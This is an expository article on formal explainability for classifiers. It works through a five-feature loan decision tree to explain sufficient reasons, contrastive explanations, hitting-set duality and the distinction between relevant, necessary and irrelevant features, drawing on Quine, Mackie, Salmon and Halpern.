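# Feature relevance and sufficient reasons: when a feature plays no role in a classifier's decision

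## Classifiers, features and the loan example

A classifier is a function that sorts inputs into classes. A bank's classifier takes an applicant's details and returns "approve" or "refuse", and a hospital's takes test results and returns a diagnosis. Explaining a decision largely means stating which inputs mattered and which did not. Formal explainability, a branch of computer science, defines such statements exactly, so that a program can prove them true or false of a given model. *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018) lists a declined loan, a rejected application to an academic program and a recommendation of surgery as decisions that people want explained, and it connects the explanations to the assignment of blame and responsibility in law. An everyday phrase like "played no role" can be defined exactly in several ways, and these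 definitions can give different answers about the same decision.

### Features, instances and decisions

The input variables of a classifier are its features. Each feature *i* has a domain D*ᵢ*, the set of values it can take: yes and no for "owns a home", whole numbers for age. The feature space is the product of the domains,

F = D₁ × D₂ × … × D*ₘ*,

that is, every way of choosing one value for each of the *m* features. A classifier is then a function κ: F → K from this space to a finite set K of classes. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, also require κ to be non-constant, which rules out the classifier that approves everybody. The product contains every combination of values, however odd. Nothing in the definition excludes a six-year-old with a mortgage.

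An instance is a point in the feature space, with a value for every feature, and the decision is the class that the classifier assigns to it. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) uses both words this way, while Létoffé and colleagues include the output in the instance and write it as a pair. Darwiche and Hirth call a feature together with one value a characteristic, so "owns a home" is a feature, and "owns a home = yes" and "owns a home = no" are both characteristics. To save space, papers often write an explanation as a set of features without values, and the reader has to take the values from the instance.

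Shih and colleagues also distinguish a classifier's decision function from its implementation. The decision function is just the mapping from instances to decisions, so a neural network, a decision tree and a printed table could all implement the same one. A claim that a feature does not matter may therefore be about the function or about its implementation.

### The loan classifier

Consider a bank that decides on loans from five yes/no features. Two applicants, Ana and Ben, have the following values.

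| Feature | Symbol | Meaning of the value 1 | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | I | the applicant has a high income | 1 | 1 |
| Guarantor | G | someone guarantees the loan | 1 | 1 |
| Home owner | H | the applicant owns a home | 0 | 1 |
| Phone type | P | the applicant has a smartphone | 1 | 1 |
| Form colour | C | the application came on a blue form | 1 | 1 |

The bank's rule is to approve if there is a guarantor, or if the applicant has both a high income and a home:

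f = G ∨ (I ∧ H),

where ∨ stands for "or" and ∧ for "and". With five two-valued features there are 2⁵ = 32 possible instances. The rule approves 20 of them and refuses 12.

The bank runs the rule as a decision tree, a model that tests one feature at a time. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) describes the structure of such trees. Each internal node tests one feature, each branch leaving it corresponds to one or more values of that feature, and each end node, or leaf, gives a class. A path runs from the top node, or root, to a leaf. In a well-formed tree, each instance fits exactly one path, and each path fits at least one instance.

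The root of the loan tree tests P. Below it hang two subtrees, one for each phone type, and they are identical. Each tests I, then G, and goes on to H only when I = 1 and G = 0. The paths through either copy are these:

| I | G | H | Leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no test | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | no test | approve |
| 1 | 1 | no test | approve |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | approve |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | refuse |

Two copies of five paths make ten paths, which together cover the 32 instances. No node tests C. This can happen in published trees too. Izza and colleagues reproduce one whose list of six features includes "sound" and "umbilicus", neither of which occurs at any node.

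Ana's application starts at the root, where P = 1 leads into the smartphone subtree. There I = 1 leads to a test of G, and G = 1 leads to a leaf marked "approve", so the run ends after three tests. Ben's application takes the same branches to the same leaf. The tree does not test home ownership, the only feature on which they differ, for either applicant, because it tests that feature only for people with a high income and no guarantor. Two other instances, the copies of Ana and Ben who filled in the other form, also end at this leaf.

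The usual way to identify which features played a role in a decision tree's output, here the two approvals, is to read out the path. Izza and colleagues note that this practice is part of why researchers have regarded trees as interpretable for at least two decades, but they think the practice is a mistake. They prove that a path can contain arbitrarily more features than a logically sufficient explanation needs. In their experiments, surplus tests almost always turned up, even in trees that a learning algorithm had optimised to be small. In one of their examples, a small tree predicts whether a user will read or skip a post. For a short follow-up post by a known author, the path tests length, thread and author and ends at "reads". Yet the tree's function returns "reads" for any short post by a known author, whether it opens a new thread or follows up an old one.

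For both Ana and Ben, the path gives the same list: phone type, income, guarantor. Phone type may not belong there, since the two subtrees below the root are identical. Income is also doubtful, because under the bank's rule a guarantor is enough and both applicants have one. Home ownership is missing from the list for both. But Ben, unlike Ana, also meets the income-and-home condition, so a clerk following the written rule could have approved him on that ground without asking about a guarantor. Form colour is missing too, though seemingly in a stronger sense than home ownership, which the tree does test for other people.

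### What kind of answer, and about what

Létoffé and colleagues sort explanations into two kinds. An explanation by feature selection is a subset of the features such that, as long as these features keep their values, the prediction stays the same. For Ana's approval, it would be a list drawn from the five features. An explanation by feature attribution gives every feature a number meant to express its relative importance, so Ana would receive five numbers. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, traces a large part of the attribution literature to Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among the players. Because a list and a set of scores are different objects, concluding that a feature with a score of zero is on no list requires an argument.

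Explanations also differ in scope. A local question concerns one decision, such as Ana's approval, while a global question concerns the classifier's behaviour on all instances. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) distinguishes the two by their inputs. A local question takes a model and an instance, while its global counterpart takes only the model and requires the condition to hold for every instance. For example, a set of features is locally sufficient for Ana if holding those features at her values guarantees her approval, whatever values the other features take. The set is globally sufficient if, for every applicant, holding those features at the applicant's own values determines the decision.

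The global question about the loan classifier has a quick answer. Income, guarantor and home ownership together settle every application. Remove any one of the three and some application stays open:

- without H, the decision is open for an applicant with a high income and no guarantor;
- without I, it is open for a home owner with no guarantor;
- without G, it is open for anyone with a low income.

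Bassan and colleagues prove that every classifier has only one minimal globally sufficient set of features, meaning one that stops being sufficient if any feature is removed. A single decision, however, may have exponentially many minimal locally sufficient sets.

Home ownership is on the global list because it decides some applications, but that doesn't show whether it played a part in Ana's or Ben's. Sufficiency does carry over from the global case to the local one. A set of features that determines the decision on every application also determines Ana's, although it may contain more features than her case requires. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) also distinguishes local from global explanations, and extends the distinction to explanations whose guarantee holds only with a certain probability.

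### Where the names come from

The logical core of the subject is older than machine learning. In *The Problem of Simplifying Truth Functions*, Quine (1952) sought a practical mechanical procedure for reducing any formula built from "and", "or" and "not" to its simplest equivalent. Claude Shannon had shown in 1938 that such formulas correspond to electric circuits, so the same procedure would simplify circuits. Quine used prime implicants, which are conjunctions of conditions that guarantee the truth of a formula but would no longer do so if any condition were removed. For example, a college-admission rule from Darwiche and Hirth admits applicants who passed the entrance exam and have at least one of a previous application, a high grade average or work experience. "Passed the exam, applied before, high grades" guarantees admission but is not prime, because "passed the exam, applied before"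 is already enough. Quine proved that every simplest equivalent of the kind he sought consists of prime implicants joined by "or". He also remarked that the full list of prime implicants gives an overview of all the conjunctions that imply the formula, which is closer to their later use in explanation than simplification is.

AI researchers used prime implicants to diagnose faulty devices well before anyone applied them to the decisions of learned classifiers. Shih and colleagues did this in 2018 for Bayesian network classifiers, which compute the probability of a class from the observed features and output "yes" when it reaches a threshold. They compiled such a classifier into a decision diagram, a graph of yes/no tests that gives the same output as the classifier on every instance. They then searched the diagram for small sets of features that, once fixed, determine the decision regardless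 of the other features. They called these sets prime-implicant explanations, or PI-explanations.

The compiled diagram can grow exponentially with the number of features. In *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, published at AAAI the following year, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018) raised this objection, noted that compilation was restricted to one family of models, and proposed using abduction instead. Abduction is reasoning from an observation back to hypotheses that would entail it. Here the observation is the prediction, the background theory is the model expressed as a set of constraints, and the hypotheses are the feature values of the instance. An explanation is a minimal set of those values that, together with the model, entails the prediction. The method works for any model that can be encoded in a language for which a solver can check entailment,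 and they tried it on neural networks. Later papers call such a set an "abductive explanation", or AXp.

Darwiche and Hirth called PI-explanations "sufficient reasons" because they wanted to set them beside necessary and complete reasons. They acknowledge that Lindner and Möllney had used the term in a 2019 paper on moral judgments. They also stress that a sufficient reason has to be true of the instance at hand, which the name "PI-explanation" obscures. "Passed the exam and has work experience" is a prime implicant of the admission rule whoever applies, but it cannot be a reason for admitting someone who has never had a job. *A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems* (2021) makes this distinction by describing the prime implicant as a global property of the classifier and the abductive explanation as a local one.

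The two lines of work have since merged. *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) treats the prime-implicant and abductive views as equivalent, but prefers abduction as the more general framework because it also covers features with more than two values and models that predict numbers. The vocabulary has merged less, and Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, still list "abductive explanation", "prime implicant explanation" and "sufficient reason" as current names for the same thing.

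## Sufficient reasons: feature values that settle a decision

All three names refer to a minimal sufficient set in the local sense, one whose features settle a single decision. In symbols, a set S of features is sufficient for the decision on an instance v if

for every x ∈ F: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i ∈ S, then κ(x) = κ(v).

In *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations*, Huang, Cooper and colleagues (2022) call such a set a weak abductive explanation. It is "weak" because it may contain more features than are needed to settle the decision.

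For Ana, the set {G} is sufficient because the bank approves all 16 applicants in the feature space who have a guarantor. The set {I} is not sufficient, because the bank refuses four of the 16 applicants with a high income, those who have neither a guarantor nor a home. If the bank told Ana that she got the loan for her high income, it would be citing a fact that is also true of applicants it refused. In *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, Marques-Silva (2022) criticises widely used heuristic explainers on this ground and mentions an explanation that was consistent with both an approved and a declined loan application.

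In a decision tree, a set of features S is sufficient exactly when every path to the other class requires, for some feature in S, a value that the applicant does not have, so one can check sufficiency by going through those paths. In the loan tree, each subtree contains the same two paths to "refuse". One requires I = 0 and G = 0, and the other requires I = 1, G = 0 and H = 0. Holding G = 1 rules out both. For Ben, holding I = 1 and H = 1 also rules out both, so {I, H} is sufficient for his approval, even though the tree never tested his home ownership. {I, H} is not sufficient for Ana, because her H = 0 allows the longer path.

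### Finding a reason by deletion

The features on Ana's path, {P, I, G}, form a sufficient set, and so do all five features together, but both sets contain features that can be removed without losing sufficiency. A sufficient reason is a minimal sufficient set, meaning that no feature can be removed from it in this way. It need not be the smallest sufficient set. Ben's {I, H} is a sufficient reason because neither I nor H is enough alone, even though {G} is smaller.

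A sufficient set of features stays sufficient when more features are added. Suppose S is sufficient and T contains S. Any input that agrees with the applicant on all of T also agrees on S, so it receives the same decision. So if a set is not sufficient, none of its subsets is. This property, called monotonicity, depends on the guarantee covering every input, and it can fail when the guarantee holds only with high probability.

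Monotonicity makes minimality much easier to check. By definition, a sufficient set of 20 features is minimal only if none of its 1,048,575 proper subsets settles the decision. Every proper subset lacks at least one feature, so it is contained in one of the 20 sets formed by removing a single feature. If those 20 sets are all insufficient, then by monotonicity so are their subsets, and 20 checks are enough. Huang and colleagues point out that the algorithms for computing a single reason rely on this shortcut.

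The simplest of these is the deletion algorithm. It starts with all the features and goes through them in some order, permanently dropping each one if the current set would still be sufficient without it. One pass is enough, since a feature that can't be dropped from the larger set still can't be dropped once the set has shrunk.

For Ben, begin with form colour and phone type. Both drop out immediately, which leaves {I, G, H}. What happens next depends on the order:

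| Step | Order H, I, G | Order G, I, H |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | {I, G} is sufficient: drop H | {I, H} is sufficient: drop G |
| 2 | {G} is sufficient: drop I | {H} is not sufficient: keep I |
| 3 | the empty set is not sufficient: keep G | {I} is not sufficient: keep H |
| Result | {G} | {I, H} |

The five features have 120 possible orders. The algorithm returns {I, H} in the 40 orders where it tries to drop G before both I and H, and {G} in the other 80. In general, the algorithm can return any sufficient reason if it tries to drop the features outside that reason first. It drops all of them, because the remaining features still contain the reason, and then it can't drop any more.

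The order does not affect Ana's result. Her other values cannot guarantee the loan without G, so the algorithm always keeps G and drops the rest, leaving {G} as her only sufficient reason.

### How many reasons a decision has

A sufficient reason, written with its values, is a prime implicant that the instance satisfies. The loan rule f = G ∨ (I ∧ H) has two prime implicants, G and I ∧ H. Ben satisfies both, and Ana satisfies only G. Sufficient reasons for a refusal come from the prime implicants of the rule's negation, ¬G ∧ (¬I ∨ ¬H), where ¬ means "not". These are ¬G ∧ ¬I and ¬G ∧ ¬H, so an applicant with no guarantor, a low income and no home has two sufficient reasons for being refused, {G, I} and {G, H}.

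Every decision has at least one sufficient reason. The set of all features is always sufficient, because no other instance matches the given one on every feature, and the deletion algorithm reduces that set to a sufficient reason. Darwiche and Hirth prove the same fact using prime implicants. A formula is equivalent to the disjunction of all its prime implicants, so an instance that satisfies the formula must satisfy at least one of them.

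The number of sufficient reasons can grow exponentially with the number of features, even when the rule can be stated in one line. Huang and colleagues give a small example with four yes/no features, in which the classifier returns 1 if at least two of the first three have the value 1. When all four values are 1, any two of the first three features form a sufficient reason, so there are three. If a rule instead requires at least ten of 20 features, an applicant who has all 20 gets a separate sufficient reason for every choice of ten, 184,756 in total. With 40 features and a threshold of 20, there are about 138 billion.

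### The complete reason

Darwiche and Hirth define the complete reason for a decision as the disjunction of all its sufficient reasons. For Ben it is G ∨ (I ∧ H), and for Ana it is just G. The complete reason can be short even when there are too many sufficient reasons to list. For the applicant with all 20 features, it amounts to "at least ten of the 20". It loses no information, since its prime implicants are exactly the sufficient reasons.

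A single sufficient reason guarantees the decision, but other people may get the same decision without it. The complete reason separates people approved on grounds that the applicant shares from those approved on other grounds. In *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*, Darwiche and Ji (2022) call two instances congruent if the characteristics they share are enough to justify the decision on both. They prove that an instance satisfies the complete reason for another's decision exactly when the two are congruent. Of the 20 applicants whom the bank approves, 16 have a guarantor and are congruent with Ana. The other four have no guarantor and were approved because they have a high income and a home. All 20 are congruent with Ben, because he meets both of the bank's conditions.

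Darwiche and Hirth allow the statement that a decision was made "because τ", where τ is a combination of the instance's characteristics, only if τ is the complete reason, meaning the only sufficient reason. By this standard, Ana got her loan because she has a guarantor. No such statement is true of Ben, who has two sufficient reasons. For cases like his, they define a longer form, "even if … because …". A statement of this form is true if, after the characteristics named after "even if" are changed, the decision stays the same and those named after "because" are the complete reason for it. Without his guarantor, Ben would still be approved, and {I, H} would be his only sufficient reason. So the bank would have approved him even if he had had no guarantor, because he has a high income and a home.

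To compute a complete reason, one needs a method that misses no sufficient reason, and methods built for simplifying formulas can miss some. Simplification aims for a prime implicant cover, a set of prime implicants whose disjunction is equivalent to the formula. A cover may leave out redundant prime implicants. Darwiche and Hirth show the consequence with the classifier

(X ∧ Z) ∨ (Y ∧ ¬Z).

The function has a third prime implicant, X ∧ Y, besides the two in the formula. If X and Y both hold, the output is 1 regardless of Z. A cover can omit X ∧ Y because every input that satisfies it also satisfies one of the other two. When X, Y and Z all have the value 1, the sufficient reasons are {X, Z} and {X, Y}, but a program working from a cover that omits X ∧ Y finds only {X, Z}.

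The omission makes Y seem to occur in no reason, though it occurs in one, and makes Z seem indispensable, though changing Z alone does not change the decision. Shih and colleagues listed PI-explanations with a procedure that builds on an algorithm for covers, and Darwiche and Hirth raise this objection to it. The loan rule avoids the problem because it contains no negations, and formulas without negations have no redundant prime implicants.

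Their own method works on a circuit in which each "or" splits on a single variable, in the form (Z ∧ μ) ∨ (¬Z ∧ ν). It first adds μ ∧ ν to every such "or". This leaves the function unchanged, because if μ and ν both hold, the "or" is already true whatever the value of Z. It then replaces every condition that is false of the instance with the constant 0. In the example, μ is X and ν is Y, so the first step adds X ∧ Y. The second step removes Y ∧ ¬Z, because the instance has Z = 1. This leaves the complete reason, (X ∧ Z) ∨ (X ∧ Y), which now includes the missing sufficient reason X ∧ Y.

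### Contrastive explanations

A sufficient reason answers the question why the bank approved Ben. One can also ask what would have had to be different for the bank to refuse him. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set Y of features with the property that

for some x ∈ F: xᵢ = vᵢ for all i ∉ Y, and κ(x) ≠ κ(v).

That is, changing only features in Y can change the decision. Ignatiev and colleagues describe a contrastive explanation as keeping all other things equal (*ceteris paribus*) and a sufficient set as keeping only the selected things equal (*selectis paribus*).

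No single change would make the bank refuse Ben a loan. Without the guarantor, he still has the high income and the home, and if he loses the income, the home or both, he still has the guarantor. But the bank refuses him if he loses the guarantor and either the high income or the home, so his contrastive explanations are {G, I} and {G, H}. Ana has only one, {G}.

The paths to "refuse" give the same answer. Each path has a set of features on which Ben would have to change to follow it. In the smartphone subtree, these sets are {I, G} and {G, H}. In the other subtree, they are the same two sets with P added, so they are not minimal. Darwiche and Ji prove that a decision tree's decision has at most as many contrastive explanations as the tree has leaves with a different class. The loan tree has four such leaves, and the decision on Ben has two contrastive explanations.

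### The hitting-set duality

Ben's sufficient reasons, {G} and {I, H}, determine his contrastive explanations, and vice versa. A hitting set for a collection of sets is a set that shares at least one element with each of them. A set that hits both {G} and {I, H} must contain G and at least one of I and H, so the minimal hitting sets are {G, I} and {G, H}, which are the contrastive explanations found above. The minimal hitting sets of {G, I} and {G, H} are in turn {G} and {I, H}, because G alone hits both, and a set without G must contain both I and H.

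The proof for any classifier starts from the observation that a set is sufficient exactly when it hits every contrastive explanation:

- Suppose S misses some contrastive explanation Y. Then Y lies entirely outside S, so one can change the decision by changing features in Y while holding S fixed, and S is not sufficient.
- Suppose S is not sufficient. Then some input agrees with the instance on S but receives a different decision. The features on which it differs from the instance contain a contrastive explanation, and S misses it.

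The minimal sufficient sets are therefore the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive explanations. For the other direction, changing features in Y can change the decision exactly when the features outside Y are not sufficient. By monotonicity, this happens exactly when no sufficient reason lies entirely outside Y, so Y must hit every sufficient reason. *On Logic-Based Explainability with Partially Specified Inputs* (2023) gives a proof with the same structure, first for hitting sets and then for minimality, that covers instances with some values missing.

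Marques-Silva credits the result to Raymond Reiter's work on diagnosing faulty devices and shows how to treat an explanation as a diagnosis. Each feature is treated as a component, which works correctly if the feature keeps its value in the instance. The method then adds a false observation, that the classifier did not return the class it actually returned. This observation contradicts the assumption that all components work. A minimal set of components that cannot all be working, given the observation, is a sufficient reason. A minimal set of components whose failure would explain the observation is a contrastive explanation.

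*From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) describes duality as instrumental for programs that list all the explanations of a decision. Duality also means that a feature occurs in some sufficient reason exactly when it occurs in some contrastive explanation, so a full list of either kind can show whether the feature is relevant. Ben's pattern also appears in *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (2021), which illustrates the duality with a short list of rules in which the sufficient reasons are {1, 2} and {3} and the contrastive explanations are {1, 3} and {2, 3}.

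With yes/no features, flipping every feature in a contrastive explanation always changes the decision. When a feature has three or more values, changing every feature in the explanation may not change the decision, because the result can depend on the new values, which the explanation doesn't specify. Darwiche and Ji describe a rejected university applicant with a medium grade average and a failed essay, for whom these two features form a contrastive explanation. A high average and a passed essay would have led to admission, but a low average and a passed essay would not.

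### Two meanings of "necessary reason"

The term "necessary reason" has two senses in this literature, both from papers Darwiche co-authored. In the 2020 paper with Hirth, a decision has a necessary reason only if it has a single sufficient reason, and then the two are the same. In the 2022 paper with Ji, the necessary reasons are the contrastive explanations, and every decision of a non-constant classifier has at least one.

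Darwiche and Ji arrive at their sense by rewriting the complete reason. Ben's complete reason, G ∨ (I ∧ H), is equivalent to (G ∨ I) ∧ (G ∨ H). Each bracket is a prime implicate of the complete reason, an "or" of conditions that follows from it and would not follow if any condition were removed. The decision needs each bracket in the sense that if Ben violated one, say by having neither a guarantor nor a high income, he would no longer be congruent with his present self.

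The two senses agree for Ana and disagree for Ben. They also disagree for an applicant who is like Ana but has no guarantor, and whom the bank refuses:

| Applicant | Decision | Sufficient reasons | Necessary reasons, Darwiche and Hirth | Necessary reasons, Darwiche and Ji |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | approve | {G} | {G} | {G} |
| Ben | approve | {G}, {I, H} | none | {G, I}, {G, H} |
| Ana without a guarantor | refuse | {G, H} | {G, H} | {G}, {H} |

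Both senses differ from "necessary feature", which means a single feature that occurs in every sufficient reason. Ignatiev and colleagues also call a contrastive explanation a "necessary reason", following the 2022 paper.

### Is one reason out of many arbitrary?

If the bank shows Ben only {G}, the explanation is true, but the same program would have produced {I, H} if given the features in another order, and nothing about Ben or the classifier favours one over the other. A lender that would rather not mention an applicant's postcode can exploit this by putting the postcode first in the order. The deletion algorithm will then drop it whenever at least one sufficient reason excludes it. The explanation would be correct, but the applicant would not learn that another reason includes the postcode.

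One reply is to report a shortest sufficient reason. Darwiche and Ji give an algorithm for finding these, because a complete reason may have too many prime implicants to go through. For Ben the shortest is {G}. This removes the dependence on the order in his case, but not in general. The applicant with 20 features has 184,756 sufficient reasons, all of the same length, with ten features each. The shortest reason also need not be the one an applicant most wants to know. Ben may care more about his income and home, which he could rely on if his guarantor withdrew.

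Another reply is to make the preference explicit. The deletion algorithm already allows this, because the order in which it tries to delete features ranks them. It drops the first feature if any sufficient reason omits it, then drops the next if any of the remaining reasons omits it, and so on. If a regulator or the applicant fixed the order in advance, the result would be reproducible and the lender could not tailor it to the case. The order would still be a choice, but people could see it and dispute it.

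The remaining reply is to consider all the reasons at once, through the complete reason or a full list. Marques-Silva takes this approach to the disagreement problem, which is that different explanation methods often give different explanations of the same decision. He argues that, formally, differing explanations are just different sufficient reasons, and that a program can often go through all of them efficiently. This answers the worry that two different explanations cannot both be correct, but it does not help a person who is shown only one of them.

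The single sufficient reason {G} is enough to show that Ben's guarantor sufficed for his loan, however the bank chose that reason. It can't show that owning a home played no part. {G} is a sufficient reason for both Ana and Ben, and it omits home ownership, but home ownership appears in another of Ben's sufficient reasons and in none of Ana's.

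## Relevant, necessary and irrelevant features

To find out what home ownership contributed to an approval, one has to look at all of the applicant's sufficient reasons together. A feature is relevant for a decision if it occurs in at least one sufficient reason, necessary if it occurs in every one, and irrelevant if it occurs in none. Huang and colleagues write A for the set of all sufficient reasons for the decision and define a feature *t* as

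- necessary if *t* ∈ ⋂ A,
- relevant if *t* ∈ ⋃ A,
- irrelevant if *t* ∉ ⋃ A.

Every decision has at least one sufficient reason, so a necessary feature is always relevant.

Ana's only sufficient reason is {G}, which makes her guarantor necessary and the other four features irrelevant. Ben's reasons are {G} and {I, H}. His guarantor, income and home are all relevant, but none is necessary, because the two reasons have no feature in common.

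The table below covers every applicant. Each row represents four applicants who differ only in phone type and form colour, which are irrelevant in every case.

| I | G | H | Decision | Sufficient reasons | Necessary | Relevant, not necessary | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | approve (Ben) | {G}, {I, H} | none | G, I, H | none |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | approve (Ana) | {G} | G | none | I, H |
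| 0 | 1 | 1 | approve | {G} | G | none | I, H |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | approve | {G} | G | none | I, H |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | approve | {I, H} | I, H | none | G |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | refuse | {G, H} | G, H | none | I |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | refuse | {G, I} | G, I | none | H |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | refuse | {G, I}, {G, H} | G | I, H | none |

Relevant and necessary features differ only in the first and last rows, where the decision has two reasons. In general, they differ exactly when a decision has more than one reason. If there is only one reason, it contains all the relevant features, so all of them are necessary. Conversely, if every relevant feature is necessary, all the reasons contain the same features, so there is only one reason.

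A decision can have features of all three kinds. Capdevielle and Cifuentes (2025), in *Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness*, give the example of a decision tree that recommends films. It recommends a non-historical, 90-minute film from 2005 with a rating of 0.85. The sufficient reasons are {duration, rating} and {duration, year}, so duration is necessary, rating and year are relevant but not necessary, and the historical genre is irrelevant.

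### Testing a single feature

A decision may have billions of sufficient reasons, but one can test for necessity without listing any of them. A feature *t* is necessary exactly when changing *t* alone can change the decision. The proof considers the set of all features other than *t*:

- Suppose no change to *t* alone changes the decision. Then the other features together are sufficient. The deletion algorithm reduces them to a sufficient reason that does not contain *t*, so *t* is not necessary.
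- Suppose some new value of *t*, with everything else as it was, changes the decision. Then the other features together are not sufficient, and by monotonicity no subset of them is. Every sufficient reason must therefore contain *t*.

As Capdevielle and Cifuentes point out, this test only requires running the model once for each value the feature can take. Yes/no features need one extra run each. For Ana, changing G produces a refusal, but changing any one of the other four features leaves the approval in place.

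A feature is irrelevant exactly when every sufficient set that contains it stays sufficient without it.

- Suppose *t* is irrelevant and S is a sufficient set that contains it. S contains some sufficient reason, and that reason does not include *t*. It therefore still lies inside S after the removal of *t*, and by monotonicity the reduced set is sufficient.
- Suppose *t* is relevant. Then it belongs to some sufficient reason, and that reason is minimal, so removing *t* from it destroys its sufficiency.

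*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) uses the first half of this proof to argue that irrelevance is a strict condition. A feature isn't shown to be irrelevant just because one sufficient set remains sufficient without it. For Ben, {G, I} remains sufficient without income, but {I, H} does not.

An irrelevant feature occurs in no contrastive explanation either, by the hitting-set duality. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features that hits every sufficient reason, so removing any feature *t* from it would leave some reason unhit. That reason must contain *t*, so *t* is relevant. Therefore, if changing a set of features can change the decision, an irrelevant feature in the set never needs to be changed. Changing Ana's guarantor and income can get her loan refused, but changing the guarantor is enough.

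### Overdetermination

Ben's approval is overdetermined because he meets two separate conditions, either of which would have been enough. An auditor who changes one feature at a time will see "approve" five times and may conclude that nothing about Ben mattered. In the earlier example, where a rule requires at least ten of 20 features and an applicant has all 20, the auditor would have to remove eleven before the decision changed. All 20 are relevant, but none is necessary. One-at-a-time tests find exactly the necessary features, but every decision of a non-constant classifier has at least one relevant feature, because the empty set is never sufficient.

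Philosophers met this problem when analysing causes. In *Causes and Conditions*, Mackie (1965) discusses a house fire that experts trace to a short circuit. The short circuit was not necessary for a fire, since an overturned oil stove could have started one. It was also not sufficient, since the fire required flammable material nearby and the absence of a suitable sprinkler. Mackie calls the short circuit an INUS condition, "an insufficient but necessary part of a condition which is itself unnecessary but sufficient".

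"Necessary part" means only that the rest of the condition would not be sufficient without it. Strevens (2007), in *Mackie Remixed*, uses the clearer word "non-redundant". In the loan example, high income is an INUS condition of approval. It isn't sufficient alone, but it is a non-redundant part of a sufficient combination, high income and a home. That combination is unnecessary because a guarantor alone would also be sufficient. Mackie calls conditions that are sufficient alone, like the guarantor, "at least" INUS conditions.

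Mackie suggests that a statement of the form "A caused P" often makes four claims:

1. A is at least an INUS condition of P.
2. A was present.
3. The other factors that make up a sufficient condition together with A were present.
4. Every minimal sufficient condition that does not contain A was absent.

For a classifier's decision, claims 1 to 3 hold for exactly the relevant features, and all four hold for exactly the necessary ones. Ana's guarantor satisfies all four. Ben's guarantor fails claim 4 because Ben also has a high income and a home, and his income and home fail it because he has a guarantor. If a cause must satisfy all four claims, nothing about Ben caused his approval, which is odd because he qualified in two ways. Mackie did not present the four claims as the whole meaning of "cause", and he noted that in special cases a cause may not be necessary even in the circumstances.

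Mackie also describes a cricket team that loses a match after its wicket-keeper, who is also a good batsman, is injured. The injured man cannot bat, and his substitute drops a vital catch. Either event alone would have lost the match, but the injury is part of both sufficient conditions, so Mackie counts it as "necessary *post factum*". Similarly, the applicant in the last row of the table has a low income, no home and no guarantor, and the lack of a guarantor is part of both reasons for the refusal.

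### Salmon's idle premises

Minimality answers an objection that philosophers raised against Carl Hempel's older theory of explanation. Hempel held that to explain an event is to give an argument, with true premises that include a general law, showing that the event was to be expected. Salmon (1971) objected in *Statistical Explanation* that such arguments can cite facts irrelevant to the event. In one of his examples, John Jones avoided pregnancy because he regularly took his wife's birth control pills, and every man who does so avoids pregnancy. In another, which Salmon owed to Henry Kyburg, a sample of salt dissolved in water because someone had cast a dissolving spell on it, and all salt under such a spell dissolves. Both arguments are valid, but the pills and the spell are irrelevant because men do not become pregnant anyway and salt dissolves in water without a spell.

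A sufficient set that is not minimal can have the same defect. "The bank approved Ana because she has a guarantor and a high income" can be a valid argument even if one of its premises is unnecessary. Requiring minimality removes that premise. It also removes the spell, since being salt is enough.

The pills are harder to rule out as a reason. Suppose a classifier predicts "no pregnancy" for every man and for everyone on the pill. Jones then has two sufficient reasons, his sex and the pills, so the pills are relevant and his case is overdetermined like Ben's. Minimality excludes the combination "a man who takes the pill", but "takes the pill" is still a sufficient reason by itself. His sex is not necessary, because the classifier makes the same prediction for a woman on the pill.

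Salmon's own test compares probabilities. Given that Jones is a man, taking the pills does not change his probability of becoming pregnant, so the pills are irrelevant. But if one starts instead from the fact that he takes the pills, his sex does not change the probability either. The two facts play the same role in the function, so the intuition that only his sex explains the outcome must come from other knowledge, such as how the pills work.

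### Causes of a classification

*Explaining Image Classifiers* (Chockler and Halpern, 2024) applies Halpern's theory of causation to classifiers. The theory represents a situation with variables and equations that determine some variables from others. An actual cause is a minimal set of variable values such that changing them, perhaps while holding other variables at their actual values, would have changed the outcome. A sufficient cause is a minimal set that guarantees the outcome in every context and includes part of an actual cause.

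Chockler and Halpern prove that the requirement about actual causes is redundant under certain conditions, chiefly that the features do not influence one another and that every combination of values can occur. Sufficient causes are then the same as sufficient reasons, actual causes are the same as contrastive explanations, and a relevant feature is one that belongs to an actual cause. Ben's income belongs to the actual cause {G, I}, although changing his income alone would not change the decision.

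Chockler and Halpern illustrate overdetermination with three voters, any one of whom can elect a candidate. If voter A votes for the candidate, A's vote alone explains the victory under Halpern's definition, even if the others voted the same way. In 2021, Mothilal and colleagues used a stricter version, which requires the explanation to contain a whole actual cause in every context where it applies. When all three vote for the candidate, the only actual cause is the three votes together, so nothing less counts as an explanation under the stricter version. Chockler and Halpern reject this as unintuitive. Under the stricter version, {G} would also not explain Ben's approval, but {G, I} would, even though income adds nothing to the guarantee.

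The match with sufficient reasons holds only if features do not influence one another. Chockler and Halpern concede that this is generally false of images, where a group of pixels showing a cat's ear tends to have a group showing an eye below it.

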